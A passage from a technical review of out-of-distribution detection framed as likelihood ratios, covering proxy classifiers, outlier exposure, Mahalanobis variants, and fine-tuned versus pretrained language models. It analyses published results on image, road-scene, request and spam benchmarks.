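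In the one-dimensional example with the wide proxy, the exact score is 1.10 − 0.44x². A logistic regression with x² as its only input can represent it exactly by learning only two numbers.

The derivation assumes unlimited data, and the estimate can be poor when the two groups hardly overlap. Suppose one classifier gives a training image a 0.9999 probability of being in-distribution and another gives it 0.999999. Their losses on that image differ by about 0.0001, but the ratios they imply differ by a factor of about 100. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites experiments in which classifier-based ratios were severely biased when the samples differed in size or overlapped poorly. The paper instead uses the ratio of one distribution to an equal mixture of both, which cannot exceed 2.

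### Class ratio estimation on images

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, applied the idea to images. Three of them had earlier built the ratio between a full image model and a local one. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect proxy images. The "universal" version uses 300,000 cleaned Tiny Images. The "local" version cuts random crops from the training images and enlarges them to full size.
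2. Add the in-distribution training images to the proxy set.
3. Add faint Gaussian noise to the images in both sets.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and use its odds as the score.

The noise gives every possible image some probability under the proxy distribution, so the ratio is always defined. If only the proxy images were noisy, the classifier could tell the two sets apart by detecting noise, as Ren and colleagues' classifier for noised copies probably did. AUROC was higher and varied less during training when both sets were noisy.

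The second step limits the ratio. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make up a seventh of the combined proxy set. If training samples uniformly from that set, the ratio cannot exceed 7, and an ideal classifier never gives an image more than a 7/8 probability of being in-distribution. The ideal ranking stays the same, by Bitterwolf and colleagues' lemma on mixed proxies. The mixture may also help in practice, because it keeps the classifier away from extreme probabilities, where large errors in the ratio barely change the loss.

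The table compares both versions with the ratio of two Glow networks from the previous section, which also used Tiny Images.

| Training data | Outliers | Classifier, enlarged crops | Classifier, Tiny Images | Two Glow networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.370 | 0.973 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.547 | 0.859 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.982 | 0.879 | 0.874 |
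| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.950 | 0.838 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.477 | 0.644 | 0.528 |

With Tiny Images as the proxy, the classifier outperforms the two Glow networks on every pair, with the largest margin on near outliers. It also needs no generative model.

The results with crops are erratic. On LSUN, the detector trained on CIFAR-100 scores 0.950 and the one trained on CIFAR-10 scores 0.370, which is worse than guessing. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, crops give 0.583, compared with 0.949 for the ratio to a local PixelCNN. Zhang and colleagues suspect that crops do not fully represent the local model's distribution. Enlarging a crop also blurs it, so the classifier may learn to flag blurry images.

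Bitterwolf and colleagues found that two estimators with the same proxy can disagree widely. They trained a classifier to tell CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, which in theory ranks images exactly as likelihood does. The classifier scored 0.712 on SVHN and 0.347 on LSUN, while the likelihood of a PixelCNN++ scored 0.071 and 0.890. They attribute such differences to random fluctuation, because noise samples almost never resemble photographs, so training does little to determine how either model ranks photographs.

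The same comparison with noised copies as the proxy gave 0.551 on SVHN for a classifier and 0.126 for the ratio of two PixelCNN++ models. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained those models with the original code and settings for the noised-copy ratio but could not reproduce its published figure of 0.931, which casts further doubt on the method's reliability for colour photographs.

Researchers have also recently tried to make direct estimation faster. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) obtains the log-ratio from a single pass through a network. Its evaluation took about 37 seconds, compared with more than 283 seconds for related estimators that use numerical solvers.

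### Adding outliers to a classifier's training

Many systems already contain a K-class classifier, and a designer can include auxiliary outliers in its training. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the scores that three such methods would give an input x if training were perfect. Two quantities describe these scores. The first, q(x), is the probability that x is in-distribution rather than an auxiliary outlier. It increases with the likelihood ratio, so the two rank inputs in the same order. The second, m(x), is the highest class probability for x given that x is in-distribution.

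The first method adds a background class, numbered K + 1, for the outliers. One minus the probability of that class is q, the probability that the input is in-distribution. A designer may use q as the score, or may instead use the highest probability among the ordinary classes. The probability of class k is q times the probability of k given that the input is in-distribution, so this second score is q · m, where m is the highest of those conditional probabilities.

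Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced, keeps the original K classes. It trains the classifier to predict the correct labels on training data and to give every class probability 1/K on auxiliary outliers. For a given x, the target is therefore a real label with probability q and the uniform distribution with probability 1 − q. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target:

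P(k | x) = q(x) P(k | x, in) + (1 − q(x))/K

The usual score is the highest of these probabilities, q(m − 1/K) + 1/K. Like q · m, it combines the likelihood ratio with the classifier's confidence.

Energy-based training works with the logits f_k, the classifier's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The energy is E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x)). A penalty pushes the energy of training data below a value a and the energy of outliers above a higher value b. Between these values, the expected penalty is proportional to

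q(E − a)² + (1 − q)(b − E)²

The minimum is at E = qa + (1 − q)b. The score is the negative energy, so it rises linearly with q. The method's ideal ranking is the same as that of the plain ratio, as it is with a background class.

These scores can disagree. Suppose there are ten classes, and a blurred photograph of a familiar animal has q = 0.9 and m = 0.3, while an unfamiliar vehicle that looks much like a truck has q = 0.5 and m = 0.9. The plain ratio ranks the animal as more in-distribution. The score q · m is 0.27 for the animal and 0.45 for the vehicle, and outlier exposure gives 0.28 and 0.50, so both rank the vehicle as more in-distribution.

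The recipe for recovering a proxy from a score shows what the class-aware score assumes. Taking s(x) = log(q(x)m(x)), the implied proxy is

p_proxy(x) ∝ [p_in(x) + λp_aux(x)] / m(x)

where p_aux is the distribution of auxiliary outliers and λ is their weight relative to the training data. If m equals 1 everywhere, this is the mixture from the first section, which ranks inputs as the plain ratio does. Dividing by m adds up to K times more weight to inputs whose class is uncertain. The score therefore assumes that outliers resemble the auxiliary set, or look ambiguous to the classifier, or both.

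If the auxiliary outliers come from the true outlier distribution, the plain ratio is optimal and class confidence can only distort it. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design and the other is the same everywhere, so the best prediction for a photograph of the common side gives every country the same probability. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to make the same prediction for poker chips, so its score cannot separate the two. A classifier with a background class can separate them easily. Even q · m works, because it is close to 1/K for the common side and close to zero for a chip.

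### Near outliers and far outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues then trained all of these detectors with the same network design, using OpenImages as the auxiliary outliers. They also tested a "shared" network, with one output that separates training data from outliers and K outputs for the classes. The table gives AUROC for four pairs, with the training data named first.

| Detector | Score | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, SVHN |
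|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | Class confidence | 0.896 | 0.935 | 0.761 | 0.823 |
| Background class | Plain ratio | 0.796 | 0.995 | 0.605 | 0.974 |
| Background class | q · m | 0.905 | 0.989 | 0.749 | 0.905 |
| Shared network | Plain ratio | 0.683 | 0.988 | 0.478 | 0.974 |
| Shared network | q · m | 0.897 | 0.987 | 0.755 | 0.917 |
| Energy | Plain ratio | 0.769 | 0.969 | 0.711 | 0.926 |
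| Outlier exposure | q(m − 1/K) + 1/K | 0.900 | 0.985 | 0.760 | 0.895 |

Combining the ratio with class confidence, as q · m, improves detection of near outliers and slightly worsens detection of far ones. For the CIFAR-100 model with a background class, it raises AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.605 to 0.749 but lowers it on SVHN from 0.974 to 0.905. The effects roughly balance over the paper's five combinations of training data and auxiliary outliers. When the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the background-class detector accepts 19.3% of outliers with the plain ratio and 19.6% with q · m, while an ordinary classifier accepts 60.8%.

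However, the ordinary classifier, which was trained without outliers, has the highest AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, so learning from OpenImages gave no advantage for that pair.

The gap probably comes from the choice of proxy, not from a weakness of the plain ratio. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used Tiny Images instead, the background-class detector scored 0.792 on the same pair with the plain ratio and 0.793 with q · m, though training also differed slightly between the two experiments. Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets, contains many pictures like the CIFAR-10 outliers. OpenImages photographs come from elsewhere, and a classifier may learn to recognise their source rather than their content. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if the two sets are resized with different interpolation methods, a network can separate them perfectly in training and learn nothing that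 works on other outliers.

A narrow auxiliary set makes this problem worse. With SVHN as the auxiliary outliers and CIFAR-10 as the training data, the shared network's plain ratio detected SVHN perfectly but averaged only 0.585 on seven other outlier sets. Multiplying by class confidence raised the average to 0.902, but class confidence alone gave 0.901. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend q · m as the safest choice when the designer doesn't know which outliers will appear.

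Training one network on both tasks also improved the features. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the shared network scored 0.683, while a separate network for telling training data from outliers scored 0.586. The in-or-out output needs no class labels, so it can also be trained on unlabelled in-distribution images.

Sometimes a designer has auxiliary outliers similar to those expected in use. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe how Roy and colleagues trained a detector of unseen skin diseases, using pictures of other diseases as outliers. Those pictures were labeled with diagnoses, so the classifier could learn a separate class for each outlier disease and add up their probabilities. This worked much better than treating all the outlier diseases as a single class.

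Outlier exposure also has a version for density models. As Zhang and Wischik describe it, training continues with the loss

max{0, C − log p(x_in) + log p(x_out)}

where C is the number of pixels. The loss reaches zero once the training image's log-likelihood exceeds the outlier's by C, and the detector then thresholds likelihood alone. For CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images as outliers, Zhang and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.758 on SVHN and 0.685 on CIFAR-100 for this method. Their own classifier scored 0.982 and 0.859.

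### Entropy as a likelihood ratio

The ordinary classifier's success on near outliers raises the question of what confidence assumes when no auxiliary set is involved. A common measure of low confidence is the entropy H(y(x)) of the predicted class probabilities y(x). As the first section explained, Zhang and Wischik read an entropy detector as a likelihood ratio with the proxy

p_proxy(x) ∝ p_in(x) exp(H(y(x)))

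The weight exp(H) is 1 when the classifier is certain and 2 when it is evenly split between two classes.

Suppose two equally common classes are drawn from N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), and the classifier is ideal. At 0, halfway between the classes, the classifier gives each class a probability of 1/2, and the weight is 2. At 2, the centre of the second class, the weight is 1.003. An entropy detector therefore flags inputs near 0. At 10, far outside both classes, the classifier gives the second class a probability of almost 1. The detector therefore scores 10 as at least as likely to be in-distribution as 2, although the training density is nearly 10^14 times lower at 10.

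Rescaling the score does not remove this blind spot. With the score −cH, for any positive c, the weight is exp(cH), which is still 1 for every input the classifier labels with certainty.

The assumption suits CIFAR-10 images shown to a CIFAR-100 classifier fairly well. CIFAR-100 has no horse class, but it has classes for cattle and camels, and a classifier shown a horse may well divide its probability between them. The ordinary classifier in the table used its highest class probability, m(x), as its score instead of entropy. The logarithm of that score implies a proxy proportional to p_in(x)/m(x), which also gives more weight to ambiguous inputs.

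### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Another approach computes the ratio on a classifier's internal features, which have far fewer dimensions than the image and reflect more of its content. Mahalanobis detection fits a normal distribution to the features z of each class, with a separate mean μ_k for each class but one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. The squared distance to class k is

MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

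The detector flags inputs that are far from every class. Lin and Gu point out that the detector estimates only the in-distribution density, so its implied proxy for the outlier distribution is uniform over the feature space.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, add a second normal distribution, fitted to all the training data without regard to class. If MD_0 is the squared distance under that distribution, the score is

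S(x) = max_k log p_k(z) − log p_0(z) = ½[MD_0(z) − min_k MD_k(z)] + constant

This method is called relative Mahalanobis distance. Its proxy p_0 has the same overall mean and spread as the training distribution but does not separate the classes. The method requires no outliers and has no parameters to tune.

Ren and colleagues explain the benefit with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. Two classes have means of −1 and 1 in the first dimension and do not differ in the others, and the standard deviation is 0.25 throughout. Outliers have a mean of −3 or 3 in the first dimension, eight standard deviations from the nearest class, which adds about 64 to their squared Mahalanobis distance. But the squared distance of an in-distribution input averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45, so random variation in the other dimensions hides much of the difference. Plain Mahalanobis distance has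 an AUROC of 0.831. The relative version has an AUROC of 1 because the 1,023 dimensions in which the classes agree cancel.

The same cancellation can also hide outliers. If an outlier is eight standard deviations away in one of the dimensions that the classes share, this adds 64 to MD_k and about 64 to MD_0, so the relative score barely changes and the outlier goes undetected. Plain Mahalanobis distance would still catch many such outliers. Ren and colleagues note that MD_0 alone works well on far outliers such as SVHN, but scores only 0.529 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The relative method therefore removes a signal that is useful for far outliers in order to detect near ones.

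Their tests all use near outliers. In the table, "new requests" are sentences from the CLINC benchmark whose purpose fits none of a dialogue system's classes, and the bacteria are those from the noised-copy experiments.

| Network | Training data | Outliers | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 |
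| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| BERT, pretrained only | Known requests | New requests | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Known requests | New requests | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Convolutional network, trained from scratch | Known bacteria | New bacteria | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| BERT for DNA, fine-tuned | Known bacteria | New bacteria | 0.559 | 0.720 |

Relative Mahalanobis distance helps a great deal with features from networks that have not been fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, plain Mahalanobis distance does slightly better on the image and request tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes most features differ between classes, which leaves few shared features for the relative distance to cancel.

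The exception is bacteria, where relative Mahalanobis distance keeps a large advantage over the plain version after fine-tuning, although its AUROC of 0.720 is still below the noised-copy ratio's 0.755. The relative version is also more stable. Its AUROC improved as the convolutional network trained and its classification accuracy rose, while the plain version's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531.

Both versions assume that features follow normal distributions, but real features often do not. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested two strong ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of outliers for ImageNet. With thresholds that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, plain Mahalanobis distance missed 31.3% of the outliers with one network and 58.2% with the other. The second network's feature vectors varied in length far more than they would under the fitted normal distributions. Images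 with short feature vectors looked in-distribution whatever they showed, which also explains why the detector often missed pictures of a single colour.

To fix this, they scale every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the distributions. Across 44 ImageNet models, this consistently reduced the share of outliers missed. Scaling also changes the implied proxy from uniform over the whole feature space to uniform over directions. The choice of network still matters. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* found that the same detector can work very well on one vision model and poorly on another that seems similar.

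### Wikipedia as the proxy for text

In FLatS, Lin and Gu build the proxy from outside data instead. They fine-tune the language model RoBERTa to classify user requests, and then store its features for the training requests and for text from English Wikipedia. Let r_in(x) be the distance from an input's features to the tenth-nearest training example, and let r_aux(x) be the same distance for the Wikipedia text. In the sign convention used here, the score is

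S(x) = 0.5 r_aux(x) − r_in(x)

An input gets a low score if it is far from the training requests and close to the Wikipedia text. The weight of 0.5 puts the two distances on a comparable scale, and Lin and Gu chose it from five candidates.

The FLatS score is a likelihood ratio if the two densities are proportional to exp(−r_in) and exp(−0.5 r_aux). The standard nearest-neighbour estimate instead makes density proportional to r^(−D) in D dimensions, so the log-ratio would be D(log r_aux − log r_in) plus a constant. The two can rank inputs differently. For example, an input with r_in = 0.2 and r_aux = 0.3 scores −0.05 in FLatS, above the −0.10 of an input with r_in = 0.8 and r_aux = 1.4. The standard estimate reverses this order because it depends on r_aux/r_in, which is 1.5 for the first input and 1.75 for the second.

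Lin and Gu tested FLatS on four datasets of user requests, using some types of request as training data and the others as outliers. The table compares the AUROC of FLatS with those of the two strongest detectors that use only the training data.

| Dataset | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | FLatS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| ROSTD | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Banking77 | 0.926 | 0.927 | 0.939 |
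| Snips | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.980 |

FLatS does best on all four, but only the gain on Snips is large. On CLINC150, subtracting the Wikipedia term also reduced the error rates of the other detectors Lin and Gu tried it with. The outliers in these tests are short requests that look little like encyclopedia text, so Wikipedia is not a realistic model of them. Subtracting the Wikipedia term may help as a background model does, by cancelling features common to all English text.

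### Unknown objects in road scenes

Hölle and colleagues combine features with a trained classifier to find unknown objects in driving scenes. They need a score for each pixel because an unknown object, such as a mattress in the road, takes up only part of a mostly familiar scene. Their method takes 1,024 features for each patch of 14 × 14 pixels from DINOv2, a pretrained image network that they leave unchanged. They then train a small network to distinguish the features of ordinary street scenes from those of objects pasted in from the COCO image collection.

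A standard classifier for this task can be very confident about features unlike any it saw in training. This is risky because pasted objects are only a rough proxy for real obstacles. Hölle and colleagues therefore use evidential deep learning, in which the network outputs two positive amounts of evidence, e_in and e_out, instead of one probability. These define a distribution over possible probabilities, and the average of that distribution gives the score

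S(x) = log(e_in + 1) − log(e_out + 1)

Adding one to both e_out and e_in pulls the score towards zero when there is little evidence. If e_out is 0.1 and e_in is 0.001, the features would seem 100 times as likely to come from an unknown object without the added ones, but the ratio is only 1.10 with them. If the amounts are 1,000 and 10, the ratio is still 91 after adding the ones. Training also penalizes evidence for the wrong class.

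Hölle and colleagues illustrate the difference with in-distribution data from N(−0.4, 1) and outliers from N(0.4, 1). A standard classifier becomes more confident further from the centre, where it saw few examples. They call this overconfident, but high confidence is correct for these two distributions. The exact log-ratio of outlier to in-distribution density is 0.8x, so at x = 6, with equal class sizes, the true probability that the input is an outlier is 0.992. Lower confidence there makes sense only if the designer doubts that the proxy outliers represent the real ones, as with pasted objects.

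The next table compares the evidential classifier with a standard one with the same design and features. Average precision summarises what share of the flagged pixels belong to unknown objects, and higher is better. FPR95 treats the pixels of unknown objects as positives, so its false positives are ordinary pixels flagged as unknown.

| Benchmark | Average precision, standard | Average precision, evidential | FPR95, standard | FPR95, evidential |
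|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly Track | 92.6% | 94.2% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| Obstacle Track | 86.6% | 91.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Lost and Found | 73.7% | 80.9% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Road Anomaly | 91.3% | 93.0% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 92.9% | 95.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Average | 87.4% | 90.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |

The largest improvement is on Lost and Found, whose boxes and pallets differ considerably from the pasted COCO objects. This supports the idea that caution helps most when the proxy outliers are a poor match for the real ones.

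Hölle and colleagues describe their evidential classifier's average FPR95 of 2.5% as the lowest among current methods, but most competitors have results on fewer benchmarks. The paper's table gives an average of 3.52% for UNO, a method trained on more data, but the four individual rates it lists for UNO average 2.40%. The evidential classifier averages 2.83% on those four benchmarks. It averages 3.0% on the four benchmarks it shares with UEM, an earlier pixel-wise ratio that also uses DINOv2, while UEM averages 3.6%.

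The detector misses some outliers because it scores each patch separately. For example, it often fails to mark the tyres of an unfamiliar trailer. Tyres are common in the training scenes, so those patches are in-distribution even though the trailer as a whole is not.

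## A pretrained language model against its fine-tuned version

Developers rarely train a language model for a specialised task from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune a pretrained model, which has learned to predict many kinds of text, by continuing its training on text from their own domain. This gives them both parts of a likelihood ratio, since the fine-tuned model estimates the training distribution and the pretrained model can serve as the proxy. Zhang and colleagues tested this ratio on large models in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. Earlier detectors for text used smaller models and a different proxy.

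### Background models of scrambled sentences

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, adapted Ren and colleagues' noised-copy method for requests to a digital assistant. They trained one LSTM on ordinary requests and a second on copies in which they replaced each word with probability 0.5. About half of the original words stay in place, although Zhang and colleagues later described these copies as random combinations of words.

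Gangal and colleagues tried drawing the replacement words uniformly from the vocabulary, in proportion to word frequency, and in proportion to the square root of word frequency. They also built a test set, ROSTD. Its roughly 4,590 outliers are sentences, such as "fix a pot of coffee", that annotators wrote after studying an existing collection of requests about topics like alarms and the weather. In the other test set, SNIPS, the outliers are requests of types left out of training. The table gives AUROC.

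| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Ratio, uniform replacements | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| Ratio, replacements by frequency | 0.936 | 0.940 |
| Ratio, replacements by square root of frequency | 0.964 | 0.927 |

Gangal and colleagues write that the ratio always outperforms likelihood, but two of the three ratios have a lower AUROC than likelihood on ROSTD. The best kind of replacement also differs between the datasets, so choosing it poses the same tuning problem as choosing the noise rate.

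Class labels helped more on ROSTD. Gangal and colleagues trained an LSTM that takes a request's class y as an extra input, which gives p(x | y). Summing p(x | y)p(y) over the classes gives the request's likelihood. This raised the AUROC of likelihood alone to 0.974, and the best ratio reached 0.982.

*Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that a background model trained on scrambled sentences learns little except sentence length. Each token adds a negative term to the log-likelihood, so longer sentences tend to get lower values. Across four datasets, the correlation between length and likelihood ranged from −0.57 to −0.83 for the in-distribution LSTM and from −0.79 to −0.95 for the background LSTM. The likelihood ratio's correlation with length was only 0.01 on ROSTD and −0.23 on SNIPS.

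A short calculation shows why. Let N be the number of tokens and h(x) the average negative log-probability per token under the in-distribution model. If the background model gives every token about the same negative log-probability, c, the score is

S(x) = −N h(x) + N c = N [c − h(x)]

Whether a sentence scores above or below zero now depends on how predictable its tokens are, regardless of its length. Dividing the log-likelihood by N, which gives −h(x), has a similar effect and doesn't require a second model.

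Jin and colleagues compared the two approaches. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, an early pretrained language model from OpenAI, and used the original GPT-2 as the background model. "Per token" in the table means they divided each log-likelihood by the number of tokens.

| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS | Stack Overflow titles | Search snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ratio to scrambled sentences | 0.968 | 0.934 | 0.700 | 0.821 |
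| LSTM, likelihood per token | 0.988 | 0.924 | 0.724 | 0.818 |
| GPT-2, likelihood per token | 0.989 | 0.937 | 0.778 | 0.824 |
| GPT-2, ratio to pretrained model | 0.992 | 0.953 | 0.798 | 0.803 |
| GPT-2, ratio per token | 0.993 | 0.944 | 0.785 | 0.827 |

With LSTMs, likelihood per token beats the ratio on two datasets and is slightly worse on the other two, so the background model contributes little beyond a correction for length. It can learn more than that, contrary to what Jin and colleagues say, because half of the words it is trained on are in their original places.

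The pretrained GPT-2 is a better background model, but the better of its two ratios never improves on GPT-2's likelihood per token by more than about 0.02. Jin and colleagues obtained higher scores on all four datasets with a detector that clusters sentence features and uses no language-model likelihoods. Its AUROC on search snippets was 0.947.

### Outliers as ordinary human language

Zhang and colleagues applied the GPT-2 idea to Llama 2 and Mistral, two families of much larger models. In the sign convention used here, their score is

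S(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x)

The implied assumption is that outliers are ordinary human language from outside the domain. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the uniform proxy by citing the infinite monkey theorem. A monkey typing at random forever will almost surely produce any given text, but nearly everything it types is gibberish.

There are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters drawn from 26 letters and a space, so the uniform proxy gives each one a probability of about 10^−143. A language model that averages one bit per character gives a typical English passage of that length a probability of about 10^−30, which is about 10^113 times as high.

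Pretraining data probably also include text from the domain. By the lemma on mixed proxies, this does not affect the ranking when the densities are exact.

The two models are also well matched. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that a ratio of image models worked better when one network started from the other's weights, as a fine-tuned model always does. Zhang and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The two models therefore share most of their weights and probably many of their errors, and the shared errors cancel in the ratio. A developer can also compute both likelihoods with one copy of the model by switching the additional weights on and off.

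### How the ratio offsets sentence length

The following example uses invented log-probabilities. A developer has fine-tuned a model on posts from a computing newsgroup. The detector receives two inputs, a question about a video card and a two-word film review.

| Input | Token | Fine-tuned | Pretrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Which | −3.0 | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| | driver | −2.5 | −6.0 | 3.5 |
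| | supports | −2.0 | −2.6 | 0.6 |
| | this | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| | video | −2.0 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| | card | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| | **Total** | **−10.8** | **−18.3** | **7.5** |
| Outlier | Charming | −8.0 | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| | film | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| | **Total** | **−10.0** | **−9.0** | **−1.0** |

The fine-tuned model predicts the question's tokens much better than the review's, with an average log-probability of −1.8 per token against −5.0. The review still has the higher likelihood because it has only two tokens, but the ratio ranks the inputs correctly. Words such as "this" and "card" add almost nothing to the score, because both models predict them about equally well. The word "driver", which is common in the newsgroup and rarer elsewhere, contributes the most, 3.5 out of 7.5.

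The ratio does not fully remove the effect of length. If a text x has N tokens and an average difference per token of g(x), its score is N g(x), so for the same average difference, a longer text scores further from zero. This helps when in-distribution texts have positive differences and outliers have negative ones, but it can cause errors when both have the same sign. For example, an outlier of 20 tokens with an average difference of 0.3 scores 6, which is higher than the score of 5 for an in-distribution text of five tokens with an average difference of 1.

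Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give an example in which the score is negative for both in-domain text and other text. The in-distribution model is a small one trained only on the domain, and the proxy is a large general model. The large model gives every token a probability of 0.1. The small model gives each token a probability of 0.05 if the text is in-domain and 0.01 otherwise. The score per token is then −0.69 for in-domain text and −2.30 for other text. An in-domain sentence of ten tokens scores −6.9, which is lower than the −4.6 that an outlier of two tokens scores. Emde and colleagues divide the score by the number of tokens to correct for length.

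In Jin and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, dividing by text length raised AUROC on ROSTD and the search snippets but lowered it on the other two datasets. A longer text contains more evidence about where it came from, and dividing by its length discards that information.

### Newsgroup posts and user requests

Zhang and colleagues' easiest test uses online discussion posts from 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data and text from other collections as outliers. The table gives AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last column shows the results of *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), which measures distances between a pretrained model's features without fine-tuning it.

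| Outliers | Llama 2 likelihood | Llama 2 ratio | *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.008 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multi30K (image captions) | 0.002 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| News headlines | 0.014 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RTE (short passages) | 0.063 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

It is unclear which model produced the likelihood figures. Zhang and colleagues define the baseline as p_θ(x), and in their formula for the ratio, θ stands for the parameters of the pretrained model. Taken literally, the baseline is the likelihood under the pretrained model, which was not fine-tuned on the in-distribution training set. But their background section uses the same symbol for a model of the in-distribution data, so the notation may be inconsistent.

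Length probably explains the very low figures in both cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that the newsgroup posts are much longer than the texts in SST-2 and RTE. A post of 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −2 per token has a log-likelihood of −600, while a sentence of 20 tokens has a log-likelihood of −100 even if its average is −5.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors should use the ratio instead of raw likelihood. The results support this, but the contrast between 0.008 and 1.000 exaggerates how much the pretrained model contributes. Likelihood per token would remove most of the length effect, and it came close to the ratio in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The near-perfect results from feature distances also show that this test is so easy that it can't separate good detectors from one another.

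The near outliers are requests to digital assistants. Zhang and colleagues reran the earlier methods on the same data splits, so the figures for Gangal and colleagues and Jin and colleagues differ from those above. The last row gives results for a method by Podolskiy and colleagues, which applies Mahalanobis distance to the features of a classifier trained with class labels. CLINC150 has 150 classes of in-distribution requests.

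| Method | Uses labels | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangal and colleagues | No | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.883 |
| Jin and colleagues | No | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.902 |
| Llama 2 likelihood | No | 0.960 | 0.912 | 0.821 |
| Llama 2 ratio | No | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| Podolskiy and colleagues | Yes | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

The likelihood ratio is the best of the methods that don't use labels on all three datasets, and on SNIPS it also beats the method that uses them. On CLINC150 it scores 0.917, far below the 0.982 of the method with labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more on CLINC150 because it has so many classes.

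The proxy may also be part of the reason. Fine-tuning on CLINC150 teaches a model both the topics of the 150 kinds of request and how people phrase requests to an assistant. The pretrained model covers all kinds of writing, so the ratio is higher for anything phrased as a request, including the outliers. A proxy trained on a wide range of requests would cancel the effect of phrasing, so the ratio would depend on topic.

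Zhang and colleagues attribute their improvement over Jin and colleagues partly to larger models, but their comparison gives little support for increasing the size further. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.995 on SNIPS but 0.915 on CLINC150, slightly below the smaller model.

### Spam and the assumption of ordinary language

Spam detection is a harder test of the assumption. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate messages from four collections and treated spam as the outliers. They also tried a proxy fine-tuned on spam. For comparison, the table includes naive Bayes, a simple classifier trained on both kinds of message.

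| Collection | Likelihood | Ratio, pretrained proxy | Ratio, proxy fine-tuned on spam | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.971 |
| Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.992 |

The ratio with a pretrained proxy works well on Ling-Spam and Enron, but does worse than likelihood on SMS messages. Zhang and colleagues explain that SMS spammers often misspell words to evade filters, so their messages are not ordinary human language. They make a similar point about SpamAssassin, whose emails contain structured header information.

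This explanation is consistent with the proxies. A misspelled word is improbable under both the fine-tuned and the pretrained model, so its low probability largely cancels in the ratio. It does not cancel in the likelihood, because the uniform proxy gives misspelled words as much probability as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues do not test this explanation, for example by correcting the spelling. Length could produce the same pattern, since likelihood would do well if spam messages were longer than legitimate ones. The larger Llama 2 model did even worse with the ratio, at 0.810.

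Training the proxy on spam raises the AUROC on SMS from 0.866 to 1.000. The detector then no longer has to handle unknown outliers, because the designer has supplied examples of the real ones. It may miss new kinds of spam.

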